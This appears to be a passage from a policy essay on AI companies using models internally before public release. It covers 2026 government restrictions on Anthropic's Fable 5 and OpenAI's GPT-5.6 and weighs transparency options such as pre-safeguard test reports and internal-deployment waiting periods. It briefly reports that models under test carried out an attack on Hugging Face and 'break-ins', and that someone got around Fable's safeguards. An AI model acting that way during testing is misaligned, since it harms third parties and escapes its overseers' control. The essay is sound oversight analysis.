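On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had to disable both models for every customer to be sure of complying. The government apparently believed that someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed only minor, known flaws, which other public models could also find. It warned that applying the same standard to the whole industry "would essentially halt all new model deployments" (quoted in Aydoğan Ağlarcı, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive*). The department later lifted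 the controls, and access began to return on 1 July (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*).

The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, so it restricted some internal use. American employees could legally keep using the model, but Anthropic did not say whether they did. According to AI Futures Notes, the order may have delayed internal use but did not delay development. The order was bad for horizon scanning because the public lost access to the model and fewer employees could have noticed anything wrong with it.

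Accounting for Fable's withdrawal raises Brinton's average gap from about 5 to 5.4 points on AECI, Anthropic's index of test scores, over about 213 days. If the whole increase came from the 19 days of the suspension, the gap was about 4.5 points wider on each of those days (0.4 × 213 ÷ 19). At the recent rate of 2.4 points a month, the public temporarily lost almost two months of progress. This estimate is very approximate because Brinton rounds the lower average.

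Later in June, the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small number of approved partners. Gold reports that OpenAI and the administration considered the model "on par" with Mythos, and that the government was approving access "customer by customer". OpenAI agreed and hoped to release the model widely within weeks.

The request, as Gold describes it, concerned customers and put no limit on OpenAI's staff. By 11 July, within weeks of the request, OpenAI was running a version of GPT-5.6 with reduced safeguards in the internal test that led to the attack on Hugging Face. Employees probably used GPT-5.6 in their everyday work too, since nothing in the request prevented it, but there is no direct evidence of this.

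More permanent rules could have the same effect. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block the deployment of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm. If "deployment" means only release, a company could keep using a blocked model for research. AI Futures Notes also lists California's SB 53 among the laws that could widen the gap, because SB 53 requires a transparency report before release. The report is probably a small burden for a company that already runs the tests. Legislators could still remove the incentive to delay by requiring the same report when internal use begins.

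### Options short of public release

Companies could give a model to vetted researchers before the public gets it. This would restore independent tests and expert analysis of strange behaviour, and the company could monitor a few thousand known people much more closely than millions of customers. But according to AI Futures Notes, a limited release loses most of the benefits of a full one. The researchers could also tell other outsiders only what their agreements let them publish.

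*Could internal model transparency tame the AI race* proposes that once a company uses a model internally, it should have to serve the model to researchers at rival AI companies. This would weaken the incentive to build better models in secret, since everyone would share the advantage. The rivals would also be expert and highly motivated critics. However, they are the people best able to use the model to speed up their own work, and they might keep their most useful discoveries to themselves.

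**Publishing test results without the model** would spread fewer abilities than releasing it. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, argues that companies should report test results from before and after they add safeguards. The results from before safeguards matter most for an internal model, because they show what a thief or an employee with an unrestricted version could do. OpenAI recently published data on its models' perplexity over time, a measure of how well they predict text, which thezvi calls an excellent sign. Such data can show whether the pace of progress has changed. But outsiders cannot repeat the tests without the model, and they will not find a danger that no test covers.

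A **deadline for announcing that a model exists** would reveal even less, but officials would know which model to ask about. OpenAI kept its reasoning model o1 secret for ten months, according to Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get*. With a 30-day deadline, outsiders would have heard about it roughly nine months earlier. They might not have understood its importance, since the announcement would not have to include how capable the model is. The company would also lose some of the protection that secrecy gives against theft. METR compares the problem to newly found software flaws, which researchers can disclose responsibly without announcing them immediately.

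**Safety requirements that begin at internal use** address the hazard more directly. METR wants companies, at a minimum, to test for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use. *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (Toh, 2026) also calls for safeguards on risky internal uses of advanced models. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) offers a more detailed proposal. A company would file a short digital fingerprint of the model's exact weights with an auditor, then wait a fixed number of days before using that version for anything except safety tests. The wait might start at 10 days and rise to 90.

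If Anthropic had filed Mythos Preview on 24 February, when staff first used it, and still announced it on 7 April, a 10-day wait would have cut the 42 days of internal use before the announcement to 32. A 90-day wait would have kept staff from using it for ordinary work until 25 May, almost seven weeks after the announcement. But the exemption for safety tests is a serious weakness, because the attack on Hugging Face and Anthropic's own break-ins all happened during tests. The wait would also need strict limits on what a model under test could reach.

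| Option | Public signals that return | Public signals still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Vetted researchers | Independent tests; expert analysis of strange behaviour | Reports from ordinary users; cases of customer misuse; anything the researchers cannot publish |
| Test results without the model | Scores for known abilities and dangers; changes in the pace of progress | Independent checks; surprises that no test covers |
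| Announcement deadline | The model's existence; questions from the press and competitors | What the model can do and how it behaves |
| Requirements from internal use | None automatically; the number and dates of new models if the auditor publishes them | Test results, user reports and incidents, unless the rule requires publication |

An announcement deadline would be much more useful if the company also had to publish the results of tests run before it added safeguards. If both had been due 14 days after internal use began, outsiders would have learned about Mythos Preview's hacking ability by 10 March, four weeks before Anthropic announced it, without the company having to give anyone the model. For a model with dangerous abilities, such reporting seems a better first step than immediate public release, provided that an independent evaluator can repeat the tests. Once the safeguards work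 well enough for customers, the case for further delay is much weaker, because only a wide release lets people find problems that neither the company nor its evaluators thought to test for.
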